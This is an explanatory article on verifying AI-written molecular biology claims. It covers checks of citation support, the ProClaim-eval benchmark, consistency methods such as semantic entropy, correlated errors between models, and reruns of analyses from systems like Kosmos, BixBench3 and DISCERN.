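Even a real paper cited with the correct details may not support the claim. Suppose a model writes "CSK inhibits SRC in human immune cells" and cites a real paper about CSK. The experiments may have used mouse cells, or purified proteins in a test tube. The claim may appear in the paper only as a possible explanation, or in the introduction as a summary of someone else's work. If it summarizes other work, the checker should find the original paper and cite that instead.

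Košprdić, Ljajić and colleagues (2026), in *VerifAI*, automated this check in a search engine for biomedical questions. The system finds ten relevant PubMed abstracts and has a language model write an answer with a PubMed number after each claim. It then splits the answer into claims, and a second model classifies each claim as supported by the cited abstract, contradicted by it or neither. The second model was trained specifically for this task and did better than GPT-4, a much larger but now old model, on a test of health claims.

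An abstract may neither support nor contradict a claim, because abstracts often omit the species, the cell type or secondary results. In that case, the next step is to check the full paper.

Earlier AI systems often failed this check. In *An automated framework for assessing how well LLMs cite relevant medical references* (2025), Wu, Wu and colleagues used a tool called SourceCheckup to test about 58,000 pairs of statements and sources from seven models. Depending on the model, 50% to 90% of responses contained at least one statement that the cited sources didn't fully support. For GPT-4o with web search, about 30% of individual statements lacked support. The questions were medical and the models are now old, so these rates are weak evidence of how current models handle molecular biology.

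A system's claims can be much better supported if it reads its sources before it writes. Affinage works this way, and the abstracts supported about 98% of its claims. The difference from SourceCheckup's results is probably due as much to this design as to better models. SourceCheckup did not prescribe how the systems it tested answered questions, and some produced the references from memory.

### What one paper can't settle

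To check a claim against the wider literature, a system has to find the relevant papers, weigh them and decide when it has read enough. *Does Recursive Knowledge Construction Help Agents Verify Consensus Claims in Science?* introduces both a test of this ability, ProClaim-eval, and a system that attempts it, ProClaim. The test has 718 claims, of which 531 concern molecular biology and the rest concern planets and atomic nuclei. The gold labels for the biology claims come from the decisions of database curators:

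| Database | Claims | Labeled "support" | Labeled "refute" |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConnectomeDB (signals between cells) | 305 | Curators added the interaction in 2025, with at least two supporting papers | Curators had listed the interaction in 2020 and later rejected it |
| SIGNOR (effects of one protein on another) | 101 | Experts confirmed the interaction and its effect | Experts judged the interaction false, or the test's designers reversed a confirmed effect |
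| ExTRI (proteins that switch genes on or off) | 125 | At least five papers agree on the effect | Every sentence that experts reviewed denies the effect |

The designers looked for interactions that had disappeared from the SIGNOR database between 2018 and 2025, and compared them with interactions that remained. Three experts reviewed the candidates and settled on 35 true interactions and 30 false ones. The designers then reversed 36 of these, changing "activates" to "inhibits" or vice versa. Reversing 33 true interactions produced false claims, such as "CSK directly activates SRC." The experts had found that the database had the effect backward in the other three, so reversing those produced true claims.

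The rejected ConnectomeDB entries show that a reference can be real and relevant while the claim is wrong. In 2020, each entry cited a published paper. Curators later rejected some because the two proteins meet inside a cell, not between cells, and others because the signal goes in the opposite direction.

The designers first tested how well a model could check claims by reading only abstracts. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 the 406 claims from ConnectomeDB and SIGNOR, each with one abstract from a paper the curators had used. Its verdicts agreed with the labels 60.3% of the time. When the model instead received the top five abstracts from a literature search, agreement fell to 52.2%. Both results are poor, since answering "support" every time would have scored 54.7%, and the model scored about 55% from memory alone.

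Most of the trouble came from how the model treated missing evidence. The instructions defined "refute" to include cases in which a thorough search finds no support for the claim, because the designers reasoned that a scientific claim carries the burden of proof. But the model applied this rule after reading only one abstract or five, which is not a thorough search. If the abstracts didn't mention an interaction, the model tended to call the claim refuted.

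Even after a thorough search, "not known" is a better verdict for a claim that nobody has tested. The broader definition also affects scores, because ProClaim-eval counts "uncertain" as a wrong answer. A careful checker that abstained on an untested claim would score lower on it than one that called it false.

### Searching in rounds

ProClaim tries to avoid hasty verdicts by searching several times and keeping a record of what it finds:

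1. An agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 searches PubMed and another index, Semantic Scholar.
2. A smaller model reads the papers, in full where possible, and extracts facts that bear on the claim. It labels each fact as supporting the claim, contradicting it or neutral.
3. The system saves the facts in a file, each with a link to its paper.
4. A separate program, which the designers call the judge, scores whether the evidence is sufficient.
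5. If the score is too low, the agent looks for gaps in the record and searches again. Otherwise it gives a verdict. The judge can score the evidence up to four times.

When an agent checks the claim that CSK activates SRC, its first search might show that CSK adds a phosphate to SRC but not what the phosphate does. An agent that can search again could then use this result to look for experiments that measured SRC's activity in cells without CSK.

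The table shows how often several methods matched the labels. The designers ran Claude Code and Codex, two general-purpose agents, with the same model and paper-search tools as ProClaim.

| Method | SIGNOR | ConnectomeDB | ExTRI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 from memory | 63% | 53% | 21% |
| Same model with five abstracts | 66% | 48% | 60% |
| PaperQA2, an agent for scientific literature | 71% | 70% | 79% |
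| Claude Code | 83% | 74% | 82% |
| Codex | 86% | 74% | 79% |
| ProClaim | 80% | 78% | 72% |

All the agents in the table did far better than the model with five abstracts, except PaperQA2 on SIGNOR, where its lead was small. ProClaim scored best on ConnectomeDB, Codex on SIGNOR, and Claude Code on ExTRI. Over all 718 claims, ProClaim agreed with the labels 73% of the time, and the general-purpose agents each agreed 68% of the time. That lead comes from the claims about nuclei and planets. On the 531 biology claims, all three systems scored between 77% and 78%.

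ProClaim also costs more to run. On the ExTRI claims, its main agent processed about seven times as much text per claim as Codex did.

Even so, some evidence suggests that the stored record itself is useful. On a sample of 120 biology claims, ProClaim got 105 right. An agent with the same model and search tools but no stored record got 94 right, or 95 when it also received the extracted facts. In another comparison, the designers gave the model the papers ProClaim had found for these claims and asked for a verdict in a single step. It got 104 right from the extracted facts, 98 from the full papers and 94 from the abstracts. Since even the abstracts worked well, finding the right papers probably mattered more than whether the model read them as facts, full text or abstracts. But the record had helped guide those searches, so its effect is hard to separate from the effect of finding the right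 papers.

Some of the labels may also be wrong. The designers dropped SIGNOR and ExTRI claims that a small model got right five times out of five. As with Humanity's Last Exam, such a filter can raise the share of wrong labels among the remaining claims. Experts reviewed the SIGNOR claims after this step, which should have limited the problem for that set. The claims are also short sentences built from templates, while a claim from a real AI-written paragraph would often be longer and have more conditions.

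### Retracted papers and repeated results

A retracted paper can pass the first three checks, because it still exists and its text hasn't changed. A model may also have learned the paper's findings before the retraction. The checker should therefore look up each cited paper's current PubMed record, which carries a notice if the journal has retracted the paper, and note the date of the check.

The reason for a retraction also matters. The betatrophin paper's main finding was wrong, so a claim that depends on it should be removed. *PNAS* retracted the commentary on the aging brain over its references and an AI-generated figure, which alone doesn't make its statements about the brain false. In general, a retraction removes evidence for a claim without supplying evidence against it. The claim is still supported if other labs have confirmed the finding. Otherwise, the verdict is usually "not known."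 ProClaim-eval is stricter. Curators rejected some ConnectomeDB interactions because the supporting paper had been withdrawn, and these claims are labeled "refute" in the test.

Repetition can make weak evidence look strong. Suppose a search finds eight papers stating that a protein slows tumor growth. Four are reviews, two mention the finding only in their introductions, and two report experiments from the same lab. All the experimental evidence in these papers comes from one lab. To find this out, the checker has to see whether each paper presents its own data and, if it doesn't, follow its citations to one that does.

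Automated systems can easily miss that several papers are repeating one result. ProClaim links each fact to the paper that states it, which may not be the paper that established it. Its designers also trained the judge to treat evidence as sufficient when it is clear and unanimous, and eight papers repeating one result would look unanimous. The labels in ProClaim-eval also depend partly on the number of papers, since a "support" label requires at least two papers for ConnectomeDB and at least five for ExTRI.

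Counting papers is especially misleading when the evidence conflicts. In the ExTRI data, a report that a protein does not control a gene almost always comes from a single paper. If ten papers repeat one positive result and another paper reports a careful experiment that contradicts it, the right verdict is "contested," because there is only one experiment on each side.

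## What consistency checks catch and miss

Looking up claims in databases and papers takes time, and some claims have no record to look up. Consistency checks avoid both problems because they need no outside evidence. However, they miss errors that a model makes consistently, and they often miss errors that several models share.

### Five checks that need no record

The simplest check is to ask a model the same question several times. A language model writes by choosing each word, or piece of a word, partly at random from a list of likely ones. Nearly all the likely choices lead to the same answer if the model has learned a fact well, but several different answers may be about equally likely if it hasn't. A single word choice can then change the rest of the answer, as *A pragmatic workflow for integrating large language models into toxicological risk assessment* explains. *Detecting hallucinations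 in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which a model was asked about the target of sotorasib, a cancer drug. The model sometimes gave the right answer, KRAS G12C, and sometimes KRAS G12D, another mutant form of the same protein that differs by one amino acid.

Rewording a question without changing its meaning can expose errors that exact repetition misses. If the answer changes, the model was probably responding to the question's wording or layout. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) tested this on 48 questions from GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options each. When Ding shuffled the options, GPT-4.1 mini, a small model from 2025, kept the same most common answer, judged by content, for only 35% of the questions. Its accuracy fell from 50% to 29%, although the sample is too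 small to measure the drop precisely. Shuffling the genes in a list had a similar effect on GPT-4.1's choice of pathways.

A checker can also ask about a claim and its opposite in separate conversations. If a model accepts both "CSK inhibits human SRC" and "CSK does not inhibit human SRC" under the same conditions, at least one of its answers is wrong.

Comparing answers from different models can expose errors that come from one model's training. If two models both lack a fact, they may make up different answers. Agreement is stronger evidence when there are more possible wrong answers. If two models give the same journal reference, that is good evidence that the paper exists, because a made-up reference could take so many forms. But if they are asked whether CSK activates or inhibits SRC, there is only one wrong answer, so any two models that get it wrong will agree.

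The last check is to search a text for statements that can't all be true. If one sentence puts the CSK gene on chromosome 15 and a later one puts it on chromosome 20, at least one is false. Other conflicts are less clear-cut, as when a text states that CSK inhibits SRC and then that SRC is less active in cells without CSK. Both could be true if something else in those cells suppresses SRC, but a checker should look into the discrepancy.

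Programs can easily miss contradictions. Many search tools convert each passage into a list of numbers and look for passages with similar numbers. "CSK inhibits SRC" and "CSK does not inhibit SRC" share most of their words and can end up with nearly the same numbers. In *Negation is Not Semantic*, Sahoo, Sasidharan and colleagues (2026) used elaborate searches of this kind to find biomedical evidence that contradicted a claim. The searches scored 0.023 on a scale where 1 means the right result always comes first, and a search whose right result always came 43rd would score about the same. For a single text, having a language model compare the claims in pairs is probably more reliable, but a text with 20 claims already has 190 pairs.

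### How semantic entropy works

Two answers can differ in wording but have the same meaning, so a program can't measure disagreement just by counting different sentences. Farquhar and colleagues developed semantic entropy to measure how much the meaning varies. The method has four steps:

1. Ask the model the same question several times. The study used ten answers for most of its tests.
2. Group the answers by meaning. Two answers belong together only if each implies the other, which a second language model decides.
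3. Estimate the probability *p* of each group. In the simplest version, *p* is the share of the answers that fall into the group.
4. Calculate the entropy, where the sum runs over all the groups and ln is the natural logarithm:

*SE* = −Σ *p* ln *p*

One of the published examples is a question about the function of STARD10, a protein that transfers lipids (fats and similar molecules). LLaMA 2 Chat 70B, a model that Meta released in 2023, gave an answer, and the researchers then sampled three more:

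- STARD10 inhibits the mTOR pathway, which controls cell growth.
- It regulates the cell's internal skeleton and how cells stick together.
- It limits the exchange of DNA between chromosomes when egg and sperm cells form.
- It regulates the breakdown and production of lipids in the liver and fat tissue.

These are four different meanings, so there are four groups, and *p* is 1/4 for each:

*SE* = −4 × (1/4) × ln(1/4) = ln 4 ≈ 1.39

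This is the highest possible value for four answers, and it correctly suggests that the model lacks reliable information about what STARD10 does. The fourth answer is the closest, since it at least involves lipids.

If three answers had named mTOR and one had named lipids, the entropy would have been about 0.56. If all four had named mTOR, they would have formed one group with *p* = 1, and the entropy would have been −1 × ln 1 = 0. Four copies of the correct answer would also give 0. Semantic entropy depends only on how the answers divide into groups, so it can't show whether a repeated answer is correct.

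Mistakes in the grouping step can produce false alarms. In another published example, the method separated answers that gave a full date from one that gave only the year, and flagged a correct answer. Something similar could happen with "CSK inhibits SRC" and "CSK inhibits SRC by adding a phosphate to tyrosine 530." The second sentence implies the first, but not vice versa, so the method would put them in separate groups even though they don't conflict.

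Checking a paragraph takes extra steps, because a model may mention different facts each time it writes one. Farquhar and colleagues therefore split each text into claims and, for each claim, had a language model write questions that the claim would answer. They then collected three new answers to each question, calculated the entropy of those answers together with the original claim, and averaged the results over the claim's questions. On 150 claims from biographies written by GPT-4, this method detected false claims better than asking GPT-4 whether each claim was likely to be true.

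### How well it detected errors

The main tests used five sets of questions, including the biomedical set BioASQ. The researchers withheld the passages containing the answers because the models would otherwise have made too few mistakes to study.

They measured performance with AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the chance that a method rates a randomly chosen wrong answer as more suspicious than a randomly chosen right one. A perfect method scores 1, a coin flip scores 0.5, and a method that tends to rate right answers as more suspicious scores below 0.5.

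Semantic entropy averaged 0.79 across 30 combinations of models and question sets, compared with 0.69 for an entropy measure based on exact wording and 0.70 for a method that had the model judge its own answer. These models are now old, so the figures are mainly of historical interest. Farquhar and colleagues stated that semantic entropy "does not guarantee factuality," because it doesn't help when a model is systematically wrong.

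Later results on biomedical questions were similar. Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs*, tested four newer but small models on BioASQ, and semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.76. They also found wrong answers with zero entropy, especially when Alibaba's Qwen3 4B answered trivia questions. To catch these, they trained a classifier to predict from a model's internal activity whether its answer would be correct, and combined the classifier's score with the entropy. The combination often helped on trivia questions, but on BioASQ it averaged 0.74, slightly lower than semantic entropy alone.

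### Errors that repeat

In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested semantic entropy on consistent errors. They recorded a model's answer to each question with randomness switched off, then sampled 15 more with it switched on. They counted a consistent error when all 16 answers were wrong and had the same meaning.

For Llama 3.1 8B on a set of science questions, semantic entropy had an AUROC of only 0.46 on consistent errors, compared with 0.88 on other errors. The 0.46 is slightly worse than chance because some correct answers varied a little, which made them look more suspicious than the consistent errors.

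This result follows partly from the definition, since the researchers selected errors that don't vary and then tested a method that looks for variation. But a classifier that uses the model's internal activity also did worse on consistent errors, with its AUROC falling from 0.92 to 0.79. In the same study, larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors than smaller ones but about as many consistent errors. If that trend continues, asking a model the same question repeatedly will catch a shrinking share of its errors.

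Results from stronger models suggest that this share may already be below half in some fields. In *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong*, Zhang, Gondara and Novikova (2026) tested GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 on finance questions, not biology. They altered each question in up to ten ways, such as rewording it, translating it, reordering the options or reversing its meaning, with three versions of each kind of change. They scored how well the answers agreed from 0 to 1 and counted a score of at least 0.8 as consistent.

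| | Right | Wrong | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistent | 19,579 | 1,213 | 5.8% |
| Inconsistent | 1,577 | 801 | 33.7% |
| All | 21,156 | 2,014 | 8.7% |

About 60% of the wrong answers were consistent. In 78% of those cases, the model gave the same wrong answer to every version of the question, so requiring perfect agreement hardly helped.

The same table is good evidence for consistency checks. An inconsistent answer was nearly six times as likely to be wrong as a consistent one, and keeping only the consistent answers would cut the error rate by about a third. Most errors were consistent mainly because most answers were consistent. But inconsistency is far from proof that an answer is wrong, since about two-thirds of the inconsistent answers were right.

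Consistency can be a much weaker sign of accuracy on harder questions. In Ding's main test, 53 graduate students each asked models a share of the questions 50 times. GPT-4.1 gave the same answer at least 80% of the time for 77% of the GPQA results. Its most common answer was right in 52% of those results, compared with 48% of all GPQA results, so consistency barely helped predict whether GPT-4.1 was right. Ding notes that a few of the official answers may be wrong, which would inflate the measured error rate.

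Consistent answers were wrong about 6% of the time in the finance study and 48% of the time in Ding's. The studies used different models and questions, but the gap is probably mainly because GPT-4.1 got about half of the science questions wrong overall. A consistent answer about a famous protein is therefore probably more reliable than one about a little-studied gene, where models make more mistakes.

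It is not yet clear why models repeat particular errors. Farquhar and colleagues mention common misconceptions in the training data. In biology, the many unreviewed database entries are another plausible source. Ang and colleagues warn that models may treat all public genome records as equally reliable, even those based only on a gene's similarity to other genes. If databases copy a wrong enzyme label to thousands of related sequences, a model could learn the label and give it every time.

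### Voting and reasoning

Self-consistency is a common method that asks a model the same question several times and takes the most common answer as the final one. It can remove occasional mistakes, but only if the right answer appears more often than any single wrong one.

Asking a model the same question several times and taking the most common answer can bring little benefit. *Large Language Model Risk of Bias Assessment for Studies in Environmental Health* describes a test in which GPT-5-mini rated the reliability of published studies five times each. All five ratings were identical in 62% of 1,019 assessments. Taking the most common rating had little effect on performance, although at least one of the five matched the experts' rating 78% of the time.

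A model's overall score can stay stable while its individual answers change. In *Performance of large language models on the radiation and cancer biology practice exam*, GPT-3.5, now a very old model, scored between 60% and 62% on each of five attempts at a 335-question exam, but only 67% to 79% of its answers stayed the same from one attempt to the next.

Many current models reason at length before they answer, which makes them more accurate but may also make their errors more alike. Althoubi (2026) tested this in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, using two sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3 model, whose reasoning users can switch on or off. Comparing each model with its reasoning on and off meant that differences in training couldn't explain the result. Each model answered every question eight times.

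Althoubi calculated the chance that two randomly chosen wrong answers to the same question would match. If a model gives *n* wrong answers, and *nₐ* of them are the particular answer *a*, this chance is:

*C* = Σ *nₐ*(*nₐ* − 1) / (*n*(*n* − 1))

For example, if a model gives five wrong answers about STARD10 and four of them name mTOR, *C* is (4 × 3)/(5 × 4) = 0.6.

Reasoning made a model's wrong answers match more often in all ten comparisons, across five sets of mathematics, science and general questions. On GPQA Diamond, the match rate rose from 0.65 to 0.77 for the smaller model and from 0.61 to 0.74 for the larger one. A model makes fewer errors when it reasons, so the two rates could have come from different questions. When Althoubi compared only questions that a model often got wrong both with and without reasoning, wrong answers still matched more often with reasoning in all nine comparisons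 that had enough data.

Reasoning also made voting less necessary. The share of questions on which a model was right less than half the time fell from 37% to 14%, and Althoubi concludes that the two effects roughly cancel out in the overall benefit of voting. For someone checking a text, reasoning still helps because it leaves fewer errors to find, though the remaining errors are probably harder to find by asking again.

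### Different models, same mistake

Two models often make related mistakes, which limits how much a second model helps as a check. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models. On one public leaderboard with 71 models and four-option questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with the 33% expected if they chose randomly among the three wrong options. More accurate models shared more errors, even when they came from different companies and had different designs.

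Some of this agreement may arise because one wrong option is often more tempting than the others. Also, if the official answer is mistaken, two models that both give the true answer will appear to share an error. Ding accounted for each model's preference for certain wrong options and still found more agreement than expected. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 got the same 14 of 46 questions wrong and chose the same wrong option for 10 of them (71%), compared with an expected 38%. In the finance study, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 shared 3.5 times as many consistent errors as expected by chance, though some of these may have occurred because the questions were hard for both models.

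Tan and colleagues found that only 9.6% of one Qwen model's consistent errors were also consistent errors for a larger Llama model. This seems to conflict with Kim and colleagues' result because the two studies counted different questions. Tan and colleagues included all of the Qwen model's consistent errors, even on questions the Llama model got right, while Kim and colleagues counted only questions that both models got wrong. A second model can therefore expose many of the first one's errors if it knows the right answer. If it doesn't, there is a good chance that it will make the same mistake.

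A larger panel doesn't necessarily do much better. In *Med-V1* (2026), three models rated how well biomedical papers supported 100 claims. Their consensus matched the human rating in 74% of cases, and the best single model matched it in 73%.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, explain why choosing a very different model may not help much. Suppose two models wrongly accept shares *p₁* and *p₂* of all false claims, and their errors have a correlation of *ρ*. The share of false claims that both accept is:

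*FA* = *p₁p₂* + *ρ*√(*p₁*(1 − *p₁*)*p₂*(1 − *p₂*))

If two models each accept 10% of false claims and their errors are unrelated, 1% of false claims will pass both. If their errors have a correlation of 0.3, 3.7% will pass both. With the same correlation, two models that each accept only 5% of false claims will let about 1.7% pass both. The second model's accuracy can therefore matter more than how different it is from the first.

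The researchers tested 15 open models from five families on claims about numbers, film reviews and other subjects, none specific to biology. In one version of the test, they used a model's internal activity instead of its written answer to judge whether it accepted a claim. Pairing models from different families reduced the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another way of reading the internal activity, that share rose slightly.

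### What a contradiction proves

Gorbett and colleagues also show how to detect some shared errors without knowing the right answers. They put two opposite claims separately to each of two models. If both models accept both claims, they have made at least one error in common, whichever claim is true.

Suppose two models judge 100 pairs of claims, each made up of a true claim and its opposite, and both models accept the false claim in 10 pairs. In six of those pairs, both also accept the true claim, and the contradiction reveals the error. In the other four, both reject the true claim, so their answers are consistent and look just like agreement on the truth. Counting contradictions therefore gives a minimum number of shared errors but no useful maximum.

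After the researchers corrected for the models' tendency to answer "yes," this method revealed 30% to 78% of the errors that pairs of models shared in their written answers, depending on the set of claims. On three of the sets, 8% to 37% of the claims that both models accepted were false.

They then tried to identify individual shared errors by training a classifier on the models' internal activity. Its AUROC was 0.82 on the kind of claims it was trained on, but only 0.64 to 0.66 on other kinds. A lab using it in biology would probably have to train it on biological claims with gold labels, which would again require a reference standard.

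Writing exact opposites is harder in biology than in arithmetic. "Activates" and "inhibits" are not exact opposites, because a protein may have neither effect, or may have one in the liver and the other in the brain. Adding "not" to a claim works better, as long as both versions specify the same species, tissue and conditions. If those details are missing, a model could accept both versions without being inconsistent.

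### When consistency checks are worth using

A consistency check that asks a model the same question ten more times usually costs far less than having an expert read a paper, and fewer repeats are often enough. Ding calculated that stopping as soon as a model's answers clearly agreed would have cut the number of samples by 60% without increasing errors.

These checks also work where nothing has been published. If a model had described the function of the gene LENG8 in four different ways in early 2024, a reader would have had good reason to distrust all four descriptions. If the descriptions had matched, the right verdict would still have been "not known" rather than "supported," because the model could have been repeating a guess based on related genes.

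Consistency checks are useful for deciding what to look up first. Contradictions should top the list, since they prove that something is wrong, as does an impossible shape in a generated protein structure. Claims that change when the model answers again should come next. Claims that stay the same still need checking against a record, especially if someone will act on them.

The table below gives an example of each combination of consistency and truth. Repeating the question flags only inconsistent claims (bottom row), so it misses false claims that the model makes consistently (top right) and flags true claims that it makes inconsistently (bottom left).

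| | The claim is true | The claim is false |
|---|---|---|
| **The model repeats it** | "CSK inhibits SRC," every time | "CSK phosphorylates human SRC at tyrosine 527," every time, because many papers use the chicken number instead of 530 |
| **The model changes its answer** | "Sotorasib targets KRAS G12C," but G12D on the next attempt | "STARD10 inhibits the mTOR pathway," but a different function on each new attempt |

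## Testing claims against data and new experiments

Some claims are too new to check against any database or paper. This often happens when an AI system analyzes a dataset and reports a pattern nobody has reported before. A checker then has to test the claim against the data or run a new experiment.

Suppose an AI system reports that colon tumors with less CSK spread sooner. There are four ways to test the claim, listed here from cheapest to most expensive:

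| Test | What a pass shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Rerun the analysis on the same data | The reported numbers follow from the data | Whether the samples were sound and the pattern holds elsewhere |
| Analyze an independent dataset | The pattern isn't peculiar to one group of patients | Whether low CSK causes the spread or only accompanies it |
| Predict a result that nobody has published | The system didn't copy the answer or fit its claim to it | Whether its reasons for the prediction are right |
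| Run an experiment | Changing CSK changes the outcome in the cells or animals tested | Other cells, other conditions and anything the experiment didn't measure |

It usually makes sense to start at the top, because a claim that fails a rerun may not be worth an experiment.

### The Kosmos evaluation

Kosmos is an AI system from the company Edison Scientific. It takes a dataset and a research goal, spends up to 12 hours analyzing the data and reading papers, and writes reports in which each statement cites a paper or a piece of code. Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues (2025), in *Kosmos*, drew 102 statements from three of these reports and sorted them by where they came from: data analysis, the literature, or an interpretation that combined the two. Expert scientists then judged the statements, using a different procedure for each type:

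- Data analysis: the expert analyzed the same dataset independently. A statement passed if the expert's results supported its central idea, even if the numbers weren't identical.
- Literature: the expert searched published papers. One obviously wrong part was enough to fail a statement, but a mix of supported and uncertain parts could pass.
- Interpretation: the expert read a summary of the relevant results, assumed it was correct, and judged whether the statement was a reasonable inference from it.

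The experts didn't see Kosmos's code or the papers it had cited. They could answer "unsure," but if they did so because a statement was unclear, the team clarified it and asked for a definite verdict.

| Type of statement | Accurate | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Data analysis | 47 of 55 | 85.5% |
| Literature | 23 of 28 | 82.1% |
| Interpretation | 11 of 19 | 57.9% |
| All | 81 of 102 | 79.4% |

(The paper gives only the percentages and the total of 102. These are the counts that fit them.)

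With only 19 interpretations, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 36% to 77%. Some of the paper's co-authors also evaluated Kosmos's output, so the judges may not all have been independent.

### Why interpretation is harder than calculation

Someone else can check a calculation by repeating it. In one report, Kosmos described a very strong correlation between a type of membrane fat and the molecule carnosine in mouse brains. An expert who repeated the analysis found that Kosmos had apparently mixed up the values for some of the mice, and that the real correlation was weak and not statistically significant.

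An interpretation also depends on whether an effect is large enough to matter and whether something else could explain it, which the dataset may not show. In the same study, polyunsaturated fats made up 31.0% of one group of membrane fats in cooled mice and 30.0% in mice kept warm. Kosmos interpreted the difference as an adaptation that could help membranes work in the cold. The expert rejected this, partly because untreated mice fell in between, at 30.6%, and partly because such a small change might not affect a membrane.

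Kosmos's work on scarring of the heart muscle shows the same contrast. Kosmos looked for proteins whose levels might affect scarring. A separate human analysis of the same data agreed on 31 of the 32 proteins each had found, and both ranked SOD2 first. Kosmos then proposed that a DNA variant changes SOD2 levels by disrupting a binding site for a small RNA molecule, but databases of predicted binding sites don't list one at that position.

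Mitchener and colleagues suggest that Kosmos tends to confuse statistically significant results with scientifically valuable ones. They also report that it often overstates its claims.

The experts judged 57.9% of the interpretations reasonable, but they took the underlying results as given, and about one in seven of the data analysis statements was wrong. If the two kinds of error are independent, an interpretation of a single result has about a 50% chance (0.855 × 0.579) of being a reasonable inference from a correct result, and even such an inference could be false.

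### Comparing a pattern with chance

Rerunning an analysis can reproduce a number exactly without showing that the number is meaningful. In *When AI Does Science*, Nusrat and Nusrat (2025) therefore tested three Kosmos hypotheses about radiation by comparing them with results for randomly chosen genes in the same data.

The first hypothesis was that cells with more active DNA repair genes respond more strongly to radiation through p53, a protein that helps protect cells from cancer. This predicts a positive correlation, but the correlation was −0.40 in data from only four cell lines (populations of cells that labs grow continuously). About 76% of random gene sets had a correlation at least as strong in either direction. Nusrat and Nusrat call the hypothesis refuted, but "not known" seems a better verdict, since four cell lines are too few to rule out a real link.

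The second hypothesis named two genes whose activity before radiation might predict how breast cancer cells respond to it. One, OGT, did no better than many random genes. The other, CDO1, had a correlation of 0.70 across 16 cell lines, and only 39 of 10,000 random genes matched it. This is less impressive if Kosmos found CDO1 by searching the data for strong correlations, because a gene chosen that way is bound to look unusual in the same data. Testing CDO1 on new cell lines would be fairer.

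The third was a set of 12 genes for predicting whether prostate cancer would return after treatment. It ranked patients by risk better than about 98% of random gene sets, but only modestly better than chance. More than a third of the random sets did at least as well on another measure, the size of the difference in risk.

### Can AI agents rerun the analysis?

Rerunning an analysis takes an expert hours or days, so a reviewer might give the job to another AI agent. *BixBench3* (Koch, Wassie and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on this kind of work. The agents received the raw data from 20 published studies, along with each study's research question and the methods to use. They had to produce 138 outputs, such as tables of genes whose activity had changed. A program scored each output from 0 to 1 by comparing it with the published version, and outputs scoring at least 0.80 passed.

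The best model, GPT-5.6 Sol, reproduced an average of 48% of the outputs in each study. Kimi K3 reached 47%, and GLM 5.2 and Claude Opus 4.8 both reached 46%. Claude Opus 5 reached 41%, partly because it put some files in the wrong format. Models averaged 37% on studies with less than 50 gigabytes of data, but only 10% on those with more than 100. The average attempt took 6.8 hours and cost $43.

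The pass mark of 0.80 may be slightly too strict. The team chose it because it was the average score of outputs that experts considered equivalent in meaning to the originals, so some acceptable outputs probably scored lower. An agent could also fail by avoiding a mistake that the original researchers made.

A failed rerun is weak evidence that a published result is wrong. Suppose an agent reruns the analyses behind 100 published results, 90 of which are correct. If it reproduces half of the correct results and none of the incorrect ones, it will report 55 mismatches, 45 of them for correct results. A match is much stronger evidence that a result is correct, while a mismatch is mainly a reason for a person to look at the code.

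BixBench3 specifies the methods, so it doesn't test whether an agent would notice that a method is wrong for the data. *DISCERN* (Huang, Tapia-Pacheco and colleagues, 2026) tests this with 203 tasks based on real public datasets. Many of the tasks contain planted problems, including damaged data and confounds. A confound is an outside factor that creates a misleading pattern, such as when a lab processes all its tumor samples on one machine and all the healthy samples on another.

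Other tasks contain software traps. In one, the agent has to map a chemical mark that covers long stretches of the genome, but the program's default setting is meant for short ones. The program runs normally and produces a map that looks complete but breaks the long stretches into pieces and leaves out part of the marked area.

The table shows scores out of 100 for five of the eight models:

| Model | Checking data | Analyzing data | Forming hypotheses | Overall |
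|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 86.1 | 76.8 | 72.8 | 78.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 80.1 | 78.9 | 70.0 | 75.8 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 85.3 | 81.7 | 63.0 | 75.6 |
| Kimi K3 | 77.7 | 75.4 | 69.1 | 73.2 |
| GPT-4.1 | 36.4 | 36.0 | 51.0 | 39.8 |

Across all eight models, the share of attempts that earned a perfect score fell with each stage, from 60.8% for checking data to 34.2% for analysis and 0.6% for forming hypotheses.

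The models also raised many false alarms. DISCERN includes some datasets without flaws, and the models accepted these in only 19 of 64 cases. GPT-6 Astra, the best model overall, accepted one of eight, while Claude Opus 5 accepted five. Eight datasets are too few to rank the models reliably, but the overall results suggest that a model's warning is weak evidence of a real problem.

Models that recognized a problem didn't always draw suitably cautious conclusions. Of the 425 analyses that earned full credit for recognizing the planted problem, 126 (30%) earned only half credit for reflecting it in their conclusions. Someone who reads only the conclusions could therefore miss a flaw that the model had identified earlier.

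### New datasets and unpublished results

If rerunning the analysis supports a claim, the next step is to look for the same pattern in data that was not used to produce it. Kosmos reported that flippase genes are less active in certain vulnerable neurons in aging mice. Flippases keep a particular fat molecule on the inner side of the cell membrane, and when it appears on the outside, immune cells may engulf the neuron. Kosmos proposed that the reduced gene activity makes these neurons vulnerable to aging.

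Mitchener and colleagues found the same pattern in another group's mouse data, though the changes were smaller. In data from people with Alzheimer's disease, four of five analyses supported it. Kosmos's own data analysis agent ran these checks after receiving the claim to test, so only the data were independent. All the datasets measured RNA, so they do not show whether flippases work less well in these neurons or whether immune cells engulf more of the neurons.

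Asking a model to predict an unpublished result guards against the possibility that it has read the answer. In one test, Kosmos received then-unpublished data from a study of cooled mouse brains. It reached the same main conclusion as the researchers, and nine of its top 15 molecules matched theirs. But Kosmos had the measurements, so it was repeating the analysis without seeing the researchers' findings rather than predicting the result. Agreement with the researchers also doesn't show that their conclusion was right.

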